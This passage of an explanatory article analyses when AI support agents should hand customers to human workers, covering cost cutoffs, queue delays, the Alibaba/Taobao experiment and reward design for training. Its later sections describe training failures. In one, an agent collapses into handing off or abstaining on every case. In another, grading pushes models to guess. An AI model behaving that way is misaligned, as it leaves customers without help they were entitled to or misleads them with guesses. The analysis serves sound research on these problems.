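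A charge of 25 cents a minute therefore probably understates what a handoff costs Priya, who has to start again with someone else as well as wait. The experiments don't show by how much, because the waits lasted from seconds to a couple of minutes and participants had no real problem to solve. They do suggest that companies can save money by shortening the wait after a handoff. In a staffing model that Kagan and colleagues fitted to participants' choices, customers whom the bot had failed to help waited 10% less than customers who went straight to a person. More customers then tried the bot first, and staffing costs fell by as much as 11.5% to 14.7%, depending on how often the bot succeeded.

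### VoiceDialer: the machine against the line

An early worked case is VoiceDialer, which listened for a spoken name, searched for it among more than 20,000 entries in Microsoft's internal telephone directory and put the call through. Horvitz and Paek (2007), in *Complementary computing*, studied logs of about 60,000 sessions from roughly a year. The system connected 45% of callers to the right person. Another 25% pressed a key to ask for an operator, and 13% hung up. The system sent the rest to an operator, 12% because it had made too many mistakes and 6% because it concluded the name was not in the directory.

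Horvitz and Paek trained models to predict, at each of up to four steps in a call, how the call would end and how long that would take. The models used inputs such as the speech recogniser's confidence scores and how often the caller had repeated a name. At the first step they predicted the ending correctly 86% of the time, 17 percentage points more than a model based only on how common each ending was.

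Their transfer rule compares two expected times. One is the time the caller still needs if the machine carries on, including the chance of ending up in the operator's line anyway. The other is the current wait for an operator plus the time the operator takes. The rule transfers the caller as soon as the first exceeds the second. In a simplified form, let *a* be the expected time still to be spent with the machine and *W* the time to wait for and talk to an operator. Carrying on takes *a* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average, and transferring takes *W*, so transferring is quicker when

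*p* < *a*/*W*.

If the machine needs another 20 seconds and the operator would take 40, the cutoff is 0.50. If the operator would take two minutes, it is 0.17. The formula has no penalty for failure because every caller in this model eventually reaches the right person, so only the time it takes matters.

The researchers replayed logged calls not used in training and varied the operator's wait from zero to two minutes. With no wait, the rule immediately transferred every caller who had asked for an operator in the logged call. The share it transferred early fell along an S-shaped curve as the wait grew. For waits of 20, 40 and 60 seconds, applying the rule at any of the four steps shortened the average call and made call lengths less variable. With the less accurate of two sets of models, the average saving was similar but varied more from call to call.

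The simulation behind these results makes three favorable assumptions: operators always give correct help, callers never hang up, and one more transfer doesn't lengthen the queue. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (Paek and Horvitz, 2004), relaxes the last assumption by combining the predictions about each call with a model of call volume and service time.

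The 2007 paper also gives a fuller model in dollars, and its terms are close to a list of what a support company should measure. The model includes a fixed cost for each call an operator takes and a cost for each caller who hangs up. It prices time with the machine separately from time in the queue, since a minute of being misheard may be worse than a minute of waiting. Horvitz and Paek suggest asking callers what they would pay to avoid such errors.

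Their model also allows for callers who hang up while waiting for the operator. They had not yet built the predictions needed to use this part, but hang-ups matter for *q*, which has to cover everyone the agent hands over, including those who never reach a worker. Suppose 10% of the provider's customers hang up and workers resolve 90% of the cases they reach. Then *q* is 0.81. Even after subtracting the labour saved by the hang-ups, the cutoff falls from 0.70 to about 0.62.

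### The delay to everyone behind

When all the workers are busy, one more handoff lengthens the wait for everyone who joins the line later. The loss from using up a scarce resource is its *shadow price*. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, object that research on learning to defer usually charges a constant fee for each case, as the methods with a fixed $6 fee do. A constant fee suits workers who are paid by the task, but a fixed team costs the same whether or not it is busy, so another case adds delay rather than expense.

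In their model, a case goes to a human when the expected cost of leaving it with the machine is at least

*c*ₕ + [*V*(*n* + 1) − *V*(*n*)].

Here *c*ₕ is the direct cost of the human's work, *n* is the number of cases already with the human team, and *V*(*n*) is the expected total future cost from that point. The bracket is the shadow price. Wang and Rachev prove that the shadow price never falls as *n* grows, so a case needs to be riskier to reach a human when the line is long. If *s* is the shadow price and the human can fail, the support agent's rule is to hand off when *p* < *q* − (*c* + *s*)/*L*.

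Suppose the provider has eight workers on shift and each case takes one of them eight minutes, so a worker comes free about once a minute. Priya waits a minute for each person ahead of her and a minute for her own turn. Every customer who joins behind her before the line clears waits one minute longer because of her, and each of those extra minutes costs 25 cents.

| Moment | Ahead of Priya | Join behind her | Her wait | Others' delay | Total cost of the handoff | Cutoff |
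|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet morning, worker free | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $4.50 | 0.75 |
| Line about to clear | 5 | 0 | $1.50 | $0 | $6.00 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary afternoon | 5 | 12 | $1.50 | $3.00 | $9.00 | 0.60 |
| Evening peak | 15 | 40 | $4.00 | $10.00 | $18.50 | 0.28 |

The $6 figure is right only when the line is about to clear. At the peak, the agent should keep a dispute it has a one-in-three chance of solving, because a handoff would cost other customers $10 in waiting. On a quiet morning at a company with salaried staff, a handoff adds nothing to the wage bill because the workers are there anyway, so *c* falls to 50 cents for the time Priya spends explaining the problem again.

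The peak figure is correct only for a given number of workers, and the company chooses that number. If it halves the shift, waits lengthen, the shadow price rises and the formula yields fewer handoffs. The company's saving on staff then becomes a reason to keep customers with the agent, and those customers lose time and are left with unsolved problems. Wang and Rachev also prove that if the cases too risky to leave to the machine arrive faster than the team can handle them, then under any rule either the line grows without end or some of those cases stay with the machine. The company can avoid this only by hiring more people or taking on fewer cases.

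Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, turn the same idea into a learning method for a system that must discover how reliable its AI is while its experts work through a line of questions. In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for sending a question to an expert, and 0.03 per round for each question in the line. The experts finish one question in 35% of rounds. If they answered at once, the cutoff would be 0.75. With the line, the cutoff is never above 0.69, even when no questions are waiting, because a deferred question might itself have to wait. The cutoff falls further as the line grows, and the system can't defer when eight questions are waiting.

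Long queues may also make the human worse at the job. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the expert's accuracy change with the amount of work already done and trains the system to keep that workload between a lower and an upper limit. On a support line, *q* would be higher early in a shift than late in it, so a handoff at the end of a busy shift can be both slower and less likely to succeed.

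### What an unresolved case costs

The provider's figure of $30 for an unresolved case might be the sum of three average costs. Half of the customers contact the company again, at $8 each, which adds $4 per unresolved case. One in ten disputes the payment through a bank, at $60, which adds $6. One in twenty cancels a subscription they would otherwise have kept, which loses the company $400 in future profit and adds $20.

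Cancellations account for two thirds of the total. If 2% of these customers cancel, *L* is $18 and the cutoff drops to 0.57. If 8% cancel, *L* is $42 and the cutoff is 0.76. To tell a 5% cancellation rate from a 2% one, a company needs to follow roughly 600 customers in each group for months, so the cancellation rate, the most influential number in the formula, is also the one a company is most likely to guess.

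A failure can also be expensive when the customer stays. Few customers in the Gartner survey were willing to return to a chatbot after a bad experience, so some will probably ask for a human next time, even for a request the agent could have settled. But the survey recorded only intentions, so people may return to the chatbot when the wait for a human is long enough.

None of this includes the harm the failure does to Priya. She is missing $42, may pay a bank charge if her account runs short, and has to spend another evening on the matter. The company never learns of this unless she complains. The company can also leave out her time in line, and the two omissions push the cutoff in opposite directions.

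| What the company counts | *c* | *L* | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own costs | $4 | $30 | 0.77 |
| Its own costs and customers' time in a handoff | $6 | $30 | 0.70 |
| Those, plus a $30 loss to the customer from a failure | $6 | $60 | 0.80 |

Counting only one of the customer's costs can be worse than counting neither. A company that adds waiting time to *c* but leaves the customer's losses out of *L* gets a cutoff of 0.70, which is further from the full figure of 0.80 than the cutoff it would get by ignoring customers altogether. The gap is widest when a failure hurts the customer much more than the company. If a customer locked out of an account loses $120 and the company loses $30, the full cutoff is 0.86. Companies could set *L* separately for such cases, since they usually know the type of problem at the start of the chat.

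### What happens after the handoff: the Alibaba experiment

Wang and colleagues' study of Taobao gives unusually detailed evidence on *q* and on the labour in *c*. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 support workers into two groups. Everyone worked as before for the first two weeks. From 15 to 31 August, the 302 workers in the treatment group supervised an AI agent that took on standardised requests, and handled all other chats themselves. The 345 workers in the control group handled every chat without the agent. Monitoring software passed a chat from the agent to the supervising worker when it detected that the customer was growing frustrated or that the request had moved beyond what the agent could do. Workers could also step in on their own judgement. Standardised requests accounted for only 39,432 chats, or 5.8% of the study's total.

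Workers were randomly assigned, so the two groups can be compared. On standardised requests, chats with the agent were about 16.8% shorter, and customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. In the main analysis, repeat contact within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from no change. A second analysis, by the hour, found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points, so a small increase is likely. Ratings rose by 0.09 points on the chats that treated workers handled alone. These workers also switched away from those chats less often, so the agent had apparently freed some of their attention. Each handoff takes back a little of that attention, which delays other customers in a way that waiting-time logs would not record.

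The evidence for the results by type of handoff is weaker, because the agent's chats were not handed to workers at random. The researchers therefore paired each of 11,069 agent chats with a similar standardised chat that a control worker had handled from the start. They matched on the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's record, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message was. Each row of the table compares the agent's chats with their pairs.

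| How the agent's chat went | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact within 7 days | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software handed off a request beyond the agent's abilities | 4,879 | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software handed off after detecting frustration | 954 | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
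| No handoff | 3,874 | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.858 |

The duration figures are coefficients that Wang and colleagues report from a regression on the logarithm of duration. Converted exactly, they are increases of 21%, 50% and 10% and a decrease of 48%.

Customers lost some time in the technical handoffs, but their problems were as likely to stay solved as if a human had taken them from the beginning. For requests of this kind, such as Priya's leftover plan, which the agent has no power to cancel, a provider could reasonably use its workers' ordinary success rate as *q*.

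Workers were less helpful when the handoff came after the software detected frustration. These handoffs came late, and the worker handled only 43% of the exchanges in the chat, compared with 65% after a technical handoff. The workers also sent fewer messages (8.9 instead of 10), asked fewer questions, and offered less specific solutions. The researchers think that workers put in less effort when a chat looks beyond repair. When workers stepped in unprompted, usually earlier in the chat, ratings fell by less and repeat contact may have declined.

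The matching can't fully support this reading because it pairs chats by how they began, and the frustration came later. Some customers become frustrated with anyone, for instance because the rules forbid the refund they want. Among the agent's chats, the software sorted these customers into the frustrated group, while in the control group they remain mixed with customers who stayed calm. Part of the 6-point gap would therefore appear even if neither the agent nor the late handoff had done any harm. The sorting also makes the chats with no handoff look better, since they had to go smoothly enough for nobody to intervene. In addition, only 17% of all chats in the study received a rating.

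Still, if late handoffs do work less well, *q* falls while the agent keeps trying, and the agent hands off too late under the stopping rules that hold *q* constant. Suppose each further turn with an annoyed customer lowers the worker's chance of success by three percentage points. If the case ends in a handoff, each such turn costs the provider 90 cents in expected failures, on top of the 50 cents for the turn itself.

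All four comparisons are with a human who handled the chat from the start. None shows how the same chat would have ended if the agent had carried on, which is what a company needs to know to judge a handoff.

### Why handoff logs mislead

A company can calculate from its logs the agent's success rate on the cases it kept and the workers' success rate on the cases they received. But if the agent judges at all well, it hands over the hard cases, so using these rates as *p* and *q* would compare performance on different problems.

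Suppose the provider receives 1,000 disputes, half easy and half hard. The agent would solve 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and a worker would solve 95% and 75%. The agent hands over 80% of the hard disputes and 10% of the easy ones.

| Disputes | If the agent handles them | If a human handles them |
|---|---|---|
| 550 that the agent kept | 79% solved | 91% solved |
| 450 that the agent handed over | 37% solved | 77% solved |
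| All 1,000 | 60% solved | 85% solved |

The handoffs raised the success rate on those 450 disputes by 40 percentage points, twice the increase needed to make each handoff worth $6. But the log contains only two of these figures, the agent's 79% and the workers' 77%. A manager who compared them would conclude that handoffs achieve nothing and might raise the price to discourage them.

Surveys can have the same flaw. In Kagan and colleagues' survey of 400 people, chatbots had resolved 34% to 42% of requests and live agents 79% to 87%. But each person described one recent contact with either a chatbot or a live agent, and people probably take different problems to each. If they save the harder problems for a person, the difference on identical problems is larger than the survey suggests.

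More data of the same kind doesn't remove the bias, and a system that learns from its own decisions can make it permanent. In Saketos and colleagues' setting, the system gets feedback on whether the AI was right only when it sends the question to an expert. If it overestimates the AI's accuracy after a few lucky answers, it stops sending such questions and never gets the data that would correct the estimate. Their method therefore assumes the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence, so the system keeps consulting the expert until the evidence justifies stopping.

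They also tested a system that simply relied on the AI's confidence, measured by how many of 20 attempts gave the same answer. On medical questions, even when all 20 attempts agreed, the answer was right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for another. This system's excess cost over the best possible policy was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning method.

In customer support, the log doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the cases it handed off. For example, if the agent hands over every dispute about an old plan, even after an upgrade lets it cancel old plans, the log won't show that it could now solve those disputes.

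The most direct remedy would be for the provider to hand over a random half of the cases where the agent's estimate of *p* is between 0.60 and 0.80, then check all the cases in that range after the same number of days. The experiment is cheap because the two actions cost nearly the same close to the cutoff. If the estimates are spread evenly over that range, choosing at random costs about 75 cents more per case than always choosing correctly. Four hundred cases would therefore cost $300 and would measure the human's advantage to within about eight points either way, precise enough to compare with the 20 points needed to justify a handoff. Customers who ask for a human should be excluded, since the provider would otherwise refuse half of their requests. The results would then apply only to customers who don't ask.

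If a company won't randomise, it can use the cutoff as a partial substitute. When it has both the machine's and the human's answer for each deferred case, it can work out the effect of deferring case by case. When it has only the human's, as a support line does, *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) uses a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares cases just on either side of the cutoff. A dispute that the agent rates at 0.69 goes to a worker and one rated 0.71 does not, but the two are otherwise much alike, so a jump in the success rate at the cutoff is the effect of the handoff.

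The design needs a separate score and a cutoff that the software enforces strictly. A language model that decides mid-conversation whether to call for help provides neither. The result also holds only near the cutoff, so the provider would learn whether 0.70 is the right cutoff, but not how much a worker helps with a muddled dispute that the agent would solve one time in five.

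## Writing the handoff price into training

Training adjusts an agent by reward points, so a company has to convert its dollar costs into points. The scale is a free choice. Adding the same amount to every outcome, or multiplying every outcome by the same positive number, doesn't change which action is better on average. A convenient scale gives 1 to a case the agent solves and 0 to a case it fails. For Priya's internet provider, whose figures are still invented, this means

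reward = 1 − cost/$30.

| How the case ends | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent solves it | $0 | 1 |
| Agent fails, or the customer gives up | $30 | 0 |
| Handoff, human resolves it | $6 | 0.8 |
| Handoff, human fails | $36 | −0.2 |

The reward for a handoff is the human's outcome (1 or 0) minus a handoff price λ of 0.2, which is $6 on this scale. With *q* at 0.90, the reward averages 0.7, compared with *p* if the agent carries on. The agent therefore scores better by handing off when *p* is below 0.70, the same cutoff as in dollars. A clarifying question that costs 50 cents lowers the reward by 0.017.

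Every reward table of this kind implies a cutoff, whether or not its designers worked it out. If success earns *S*, failure earns *F* and a handoff earns *H* on average, the cutoff is

(*H* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*).

The human's outcome is usually missing during training. If the agent practises on a past conversation eight times and hands off in three, no worker receives those three cases, so developers have to estimate the outcome. The simplest estimate is a flat reward of 0.7 for every handoff. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a flat reward for language models that solve reasoning problems. The model can output a special token that ends its answer and triggers a refusal or a deferral. It then earns a fixed amount between 0 and 1, which the developers tune to control how often it stops. In customer support, a flat reward ignores differences in *q*. A dispute at *p* = 0.50 should stay with the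 agent if *q* is only 0.60, but a flat 0.7 teaches the agent to hand it off. Developers can reduce this error by estimating *q* separately for each type of problem from the workers' records.

Discounting, which many reinforcement learning methods use to shrink later rewards, can also distort the handoff price. With a discount of 5% per turn, a success ten turns from now counts as 0.60, less than the reward for an immediate handoff, so the agent would hand off disputes it was certain to solve. Subtracting 0.017 per question instead removes only 0.17 over ten turns, and the penalty corresponds to a real cost.

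### A handoff that earns no credit

Suppose the developers give a point only when the agent itself solves the case, and still subtract 0.2 for a handoff. A handoff then earns −0.2 whatever the worker does, while even a hopeless guess earns 0. Without the penalty, a handoff earns 0 and a guess earns *p* on average, which is never less, so handing off still never scores better than guessing, however hard the case.

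Exam-style grading of language models creates the same incentive. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument formally, showing that abstaining is never a model's best choice under this grading. It names eight widely cited benchmarks graded this way, including MATH and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers.

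The mistake is to give a handoff the same score as a failure. A handoff could still score zero if failure scored −2.33, and the cutoff would remain 0.70. The mistake is larger in customer support than on an exam, because "I don't know" leaves an exam question unanswered, whereas a worker resolves nine in ten of the provider's handoffs.

Stoianov and colleagues trained their referral-programme agent with a reward that comes close to the no-credit error. A handoff could earn credit only if the customer's last message contained words that ask for an operator, or if the case needed nothing from the knowledge base and none of the sampled attempts had looked up the customer's records. Every other handoff scored zero. No text answer could score below zero, and an answer with well-supported statements earned 0.3 before penalties even if it covered nothing in the human operator's reply. A customer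 who rejects the agent's explanation for the third time without mentioning an operator is a good candidate for a handoff, but this reward gave the agent no reason to hand off if any sampled attempt had opened the customer's records.

They tested the agent on 500 conversations that an older bot had failed to finish and a human operator had then handled. It answered 88.9% of them in text, against 60.2% for a version trained to imitate a stronger model. However, only 71.5% of its outcomes addressed the customer's need, against 80.4% for the imitating version. The reward for handoffs explains only part of the gap in text answers, since the imitating version handed off 11.0% of conversations and sent another 22.9% back to general routing. The agent also did well with real customers, and reviewers found a critical error in only 0.7% of the segments they checked. Its job was to explain the rules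 of one programme, so a well-supported answer was often enough. The same reward would be riskier for a billing agent, whose cases often need an action that only a worker can take.

### A handoff that costs nothing

If the reward credits the human's outcome but subtracts nothing for the handoff, the provider's cutoff rises to 0.90. If developers instead score every handoff as a success, no other action can earn the agent a higher reward than handing off.

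The disputes in the handoff-log example illustrate the loss from each error. The agent would solve 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half, while a worker would solve 95% and 75%.

| Reward for a handoff | Disputes the agent learns to hand off | Cost per 1,000 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Human's outcome minus 0.2 | The 500 hard ones | $8,250 |
| Nothing | None | $12,000 |
| Human's outcome, no price | All | $10,500 |

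Here, giving no credit for handoffs wastes more money than charging nothing for them, but this depends on the mix of disputes. With nine easy disputes for every hard one, giving no credit wastes $750 per 1,000 disputes, while charging nothing wastes $4,050.

### An early case: booking a restaurant table

Rajendran, Ganhotra and Polymenakos (2019), in *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog with Maximal User Task Success*, used explicit rewards to train a system to decide when to hand off to a human, before large language models were in common use. The system booked restaurant tables in simulated conversations. The researchers removed certain user behaviours from the training data, such as asking for a restaurant's phone number, so that these first appeared in the test. On its own, the dialogue model got 81.7% of its turns right but completed only 3.7% of conversations without a mistake.

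A small classifier decided at each turn whether the model or a human should reply, and it was trained by reinforcement learning during the test itself. It earned +1 for choosing the human, +2 for choosing the model when the model was right, and −4 when the model was wrong. These rewards imply that the classifier should choose the model only when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + 4)/(2 + 4), or 83%. In a second table the rewards were +1, +3 and −3, which lowers the cutoff to (1 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 67%.

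| Rewards (human, model right, model wrong) | Implied cutoff | Turns the model handled | Turns answered correctly | Conversations without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +2, −4 | 83% | 52.0% | 92.9% | 33.5% |
| +1, +3, −3 | 67% | 58.8% | 91.3% | 26.5% |

Both rows use the same dialogue model, so only the classifier's decisions differ. With the lower cutoff, the model handled an additional 6.9% of all turns and made errors on an additional 1.5% of all turns. It was therefore right on about 78% of the extra turns, which is between the two cutoffs, as the theory predicts.

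The agreement could be partly luck. Each figure averages five runs with the conversations in different orders, and the runs varied a good deal. In one run with the stricter table, the model handled 65% of turns, more than in four of the five runs with the looser table. When the researchers also let the dialogue model learn from the human's replies, it handled more turns and the system made fewer errors (64.1% of turns and 96.3% correct under the stricter table). A handoff then has a benefit that the reward table leaves out, because the model learns from the human's reply how to handle similar turns later.

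Rajendran and colleagues assumed that the human is always right and that users always report correctly whether a reply was right. In their tables, the price of a human turn is 0.17 or 0.33 on a scale where failure is 0 and success is 1. For a company that loses $30 on a failure, that is $5 or $10. They also scored each turn separately, but a support agent needs one score for the whole case, because a case with nine good replies and one wrong refund is still a failure.

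### Why an agent may learn a different price

The cutoff formula describes an agent that finds the highest-scoring behaviour. Training moves in small steps and may not reach that behaviour, even if the reward table is correct.

Many developers use GRPO, a method that samples several attempts at the same conversation and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each attempt's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose seven of eight attempts hand off for a flat 0.7 and one carries on. That attempt scores 0.3 more than the others if it succeeds and 0.7 less if it fails, but after the division its result is 2.65 or −2.65. One success now offsets one failure, so the agent learns to carry on whenever *p* is above 0.50.

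Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove this result for models that can answer or abstain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. When most attempts abstain, dividing by the standard deviation makes the penalty for a wrong answer 1, whatever value the developers set. *TIAR* (2026) derives the same 50% cutoff for a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With that cutoff, the provider's agent would keep a dispute at *p* = 0.60, at an average cost of $12, although a handoff costs $9. Stoianov and colleagues avoided the problem by subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation.

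Che and colleagues also describe how training can end with a model that abstains on everything, which can happen when answering every question scores worse on average than answering none. The provider's mixed disputes meet that condition, since handing over all of them earns 0.65 on average and handing over none earns 0.60. Early in training, learning to hand off a hard dispute tends to make the agent more likely to hand off easy ones too. As it hands off more often, fewer attempts remain in which it could succeed. Once all eight attempts at a conversation hand off for the same reward, none scores better than the others and the agent learns nothing from the group. *KARL* (2026) reports this collapse in question-answering models trained with the +1, 0, −1 reward.

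Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that in their setting its pull back toward that model fades together with the reward's influence as the chance of answering approaches zero. In their test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training stopped the model from answering questions that it could still solve within ten steps. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model started answering again late in training. Their full theorem covers a simplified type of model, and they note that ordinary language models don't meet some of its conditions, so it is more a warning about what can happen than a forecast.

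The collapse is easy to miss because the average reward goes up. For the provider, the average would rise from 0.60 to 0.65 even though the agent had stopped solving disputes. The best achievable average is 0.725. Developers can catch the problem by tracking the handoff rate on easy cases separately.

### A limit instead of a fixed price

A company may know how many handoffs it can staff without knowing what each one costs. It can then set a limit and learn the price during training. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for compensation vouchers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Its agent handles complaints about late or cold food, and at each turn it can only chat or issue a voucher, not hand off to a human.

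The researchers wanted the agent to satisfy customers while issuing vouchers in no more than 30% of conversations. The standard technique, a *Lagrange multiplier*, turns the limit into a price λ on each voucher. The price goes up while the agent exceeds the limit and comes down when it stays below. Training reinforces each turn in proportion to its *advantage*,

Norm(*R*ₒ + *R*ₚ − λ × *v*).

*R*ₒ is the satisfaction score that a simulated customer gives at the end of the conversation. *R*ₚ is a second model's rating of the single turn, based, for example, on whether the agent asked for the facts before offering anything. *v* is 1 if the agent issues a voucher in that turn and 0 otherwise. Norm subtracts the average over all turns and divides by the standard deviation.

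After each training step *k*, a controller compares the current voucher rate with the limit. If *e*ₖ is the rate minus the limit, the new price is

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + *K*_P × *e*ₖ + *K*_I × (sum of all errors so far) + *K*_D × (change in the error),

with the result kept between 0 and a maximum of 5. The *K*s are constants that set the strength of each correction. The first correction responds to the current overshoot, the second to an overshoot that persists, and the third to whether the overshoot is growing or shrinking. Engineers call this a PID controller, and many thermostats use one.

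Gao and colleagues compared four versions on simulated customers, with satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Version | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| No price | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Adjustable price, simpler controller | 34.5% | Not compared here |
| Fixed price | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Adjustable price, full controller | 30.8% | 2.74 |

The full controller came closest to the 30% limit, though it still went slightly over. The same model gave vouchers in 34.6% of conversations on an easier set of customers, while a larger model stayed under the limit on both sets (27.5% and 28.7%). The fixed price produced too few vouchers, but only one was tested, and it was too high. A lower one might also have reached 30%. The practical advantage of the controller is that nobody has to find that price by trial and error. It also corrects for distortions such as the one from dividing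 by the standard deviation, because it reacts to what the agent does.

With a second target of 20%, the controller raised the price sharply at the start and again around step 60, when the agent began to issue more vouchers. With a target of 30%, one early increase was enough. A single limit can therefore lead to very different prices at different points in training, and the company may never look at them.

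The mathematics applies to handoffs if *v* marks a turn that hands the customer over, but the outcome term is harder to adapt. The final satisfaction score includes a voucher's effect because the agent keeps talking to the customer after giving one. A handoff ends the agent's part, so the simulation would need a worker, a queue and a chance that the worker fails. Without them, the handoff earns no credit for the worker's success, and the controller adds a rising price on top of that error.

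A limit on handoffs suits a team of fixed size, and the price the controller finds is then the shadow price of the workers' time. If a provider buys labour by the minute, it already knows what it pays, so a fixed price suits it. When a company sets the limit below what its costs justify, the controller raises the price above the real cost of a handoff, which is how a containment target works.

### Stating the price in the instructions

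Either method builds a single handoff price into the agent. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that each penalty for wrong answers gives a model one balance between accuracy and willingness to answer, so a company whose costs change generally has to retrain the model or choose another. The provider's costs change during the day, so its cutoff is 0.75 on a quiet morning and 0.28 at the evening peak, and it can't retrain the agent in between.

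Developers could instead write the costs into the agent's instructions and update them as the queue grows. Kalai and colleagues similarly suggest stating the required confidence in each test question. The evidence on whether models follow such instructions is mixed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that the leading models of the time barely responded to penalties stated in the prompt. The researchers then trained models with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty for a wrong one. Separate models, each trained with one penalty, did better than a single model trained with many.

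DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied this question with their yes-or-no predictions about loans, hotel bookings and similar cases. They first measured the cutoffs models use when they aren't told the costs. They gave each model a hint with a stated accuracy, such as "91% of applications were approved" for applicants with a high credit score, and recorded how often it escalated to a person at each accuracy. A model's implicit cutoff is the accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

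| Model | Implicit cutoff |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A cutoff above 100% comes from extending a fitted line, and means the model would escalate more than half the time even with a perfect hint. Neither model size nor model family predicts the cutoff, so a company that replaces GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano to save money could see its handoff rate jump without changing any instructions.

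They also proved two theorems about the case where the person is always right. If the model's estimates are calibrated, only Chow's cutoff of 1 − *c*/*L* minimises the expected cost. If the estimates are too high or too low by a constant amount, the model in effect uses a shifted cutoff, and the cost increases with the size of the error. For example, if the provider's agent always overestimates its chance of being right by 10 points, then at a stated cutoff of 0.70 it hands off only when its real chance is below 0.60. If disputes are spread evenly over *p*, this costs 15 cents per dispute. A 20-point error costs 60 cents, four times as much.

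No single stated cutoff can correct GPT-5-mini's errors, because they went in opposite directions on different types of case. If the error had been constant, the provider could have corrected it by setting the stated cutoff to 0.80. Training on real outcomes can correct the errors on each type separately if the outcomes are recorded properly.

In the next experiment, the researchers told the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. They counted how often the models chose the action with the lower expected cost.

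| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before deciding | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B used the cost information only when it could reason at length first. The runs with more reasoning had 50 scenarios per condition and the others had 250, so the percentages are rough. Even the best combination chose the more expensive action in about one case in eight.

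Fine-tuning worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, computing the error rate, multiplying it by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly almost every time, at cost ratios from 2 to 50 and on a type of task it hadn't trained on, which suggests it learned the calculation rather than a list of answers.

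Then they removed the hint, and the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up its accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates how well it did, because at extreme cost ratios almost any estimate leads to the right action. At a ratio of 50, the cutoff is 98%, so a model that estimates its accuracy at 80% escalates whatever its real accuracy is. At a ratio of 4, only 48% to 68% of its choices were correct. The provider's ratio is 5, which is in the same range where the choice is sensitive to the estimate.

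None of these tasks is a support conversation. The fine-tuning taught the model to apply a price when a hint gives it *p*, its chance of solving the task, but a support agent has to work out *p* from the conversation.

### A separate handoff classifier

One alternative is to take the handoff out of the agent's reward and leave it to a second model that estimates *p* or a similar score. The company then applies the price by choosing the score threshold for a handoff. *TACIT-Switch* works this way for switches from a cheap model to a stronger one. It first learns a score for when to switch, and developers account for the costs only when they choose the threshold on development data, which are examples set aside for tuning. The provider could move its threshold as the queue grows without retraining.

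Che and colleagues recommend a similar separation as the cure for the collapse into abstaining. Their model answers every question during training and must also report its confidence, and the software abstains only later, when the report is below the threshold. The confidence report earns

1 − (*Y* − *r*)²,

where *r* is the reported confidence and *Y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This score rewards honesty. If the real chance is 0.6, a report of 0.6 earns 0.76 on average, and a report of 0.9 earns 0.67. In their experiments on language models of two sizes, this training improved accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered, all at once. In customer support it needs the outcome of cases that the agent carried through to the end, including some that it would normally hand off.

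*To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) describes the separate classifier that Intercom uses in live support with its agent, Fin. After each customer message, the classifier chooses whether to hand off, offer a handoff or let Fin answer. Businesses can add their own rules, such as an immediate handoff for any question about a specific order, and the classifier has to identify the rule that applied. Conversations with such rules made up 75% of the traffic.

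A large language model made these decisions at first, but it was slow and gave the engineers little control over the thresholds. They tried training smaller language models on 100,000 examples labelled with the large model's decisions, then tried a plain text classifier that ignored the businesses' rules. The final version is a text classifier, trained on 4 million examples, that predicts the decision, the reason and the applicable rules together. It handles about 90% of cases, and a large language model handles the rest, which are mostly very long or complicated.

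In a randomised test, the new router raised Fin's resolution rate, cut the delay in detecting handoffs by half a second, and made each resolution about 3% cheaper. Resolutions confirmed by the customer also rose, which is more convincing than the overall increase because Intercom counts some customers who leave silently as resolved.

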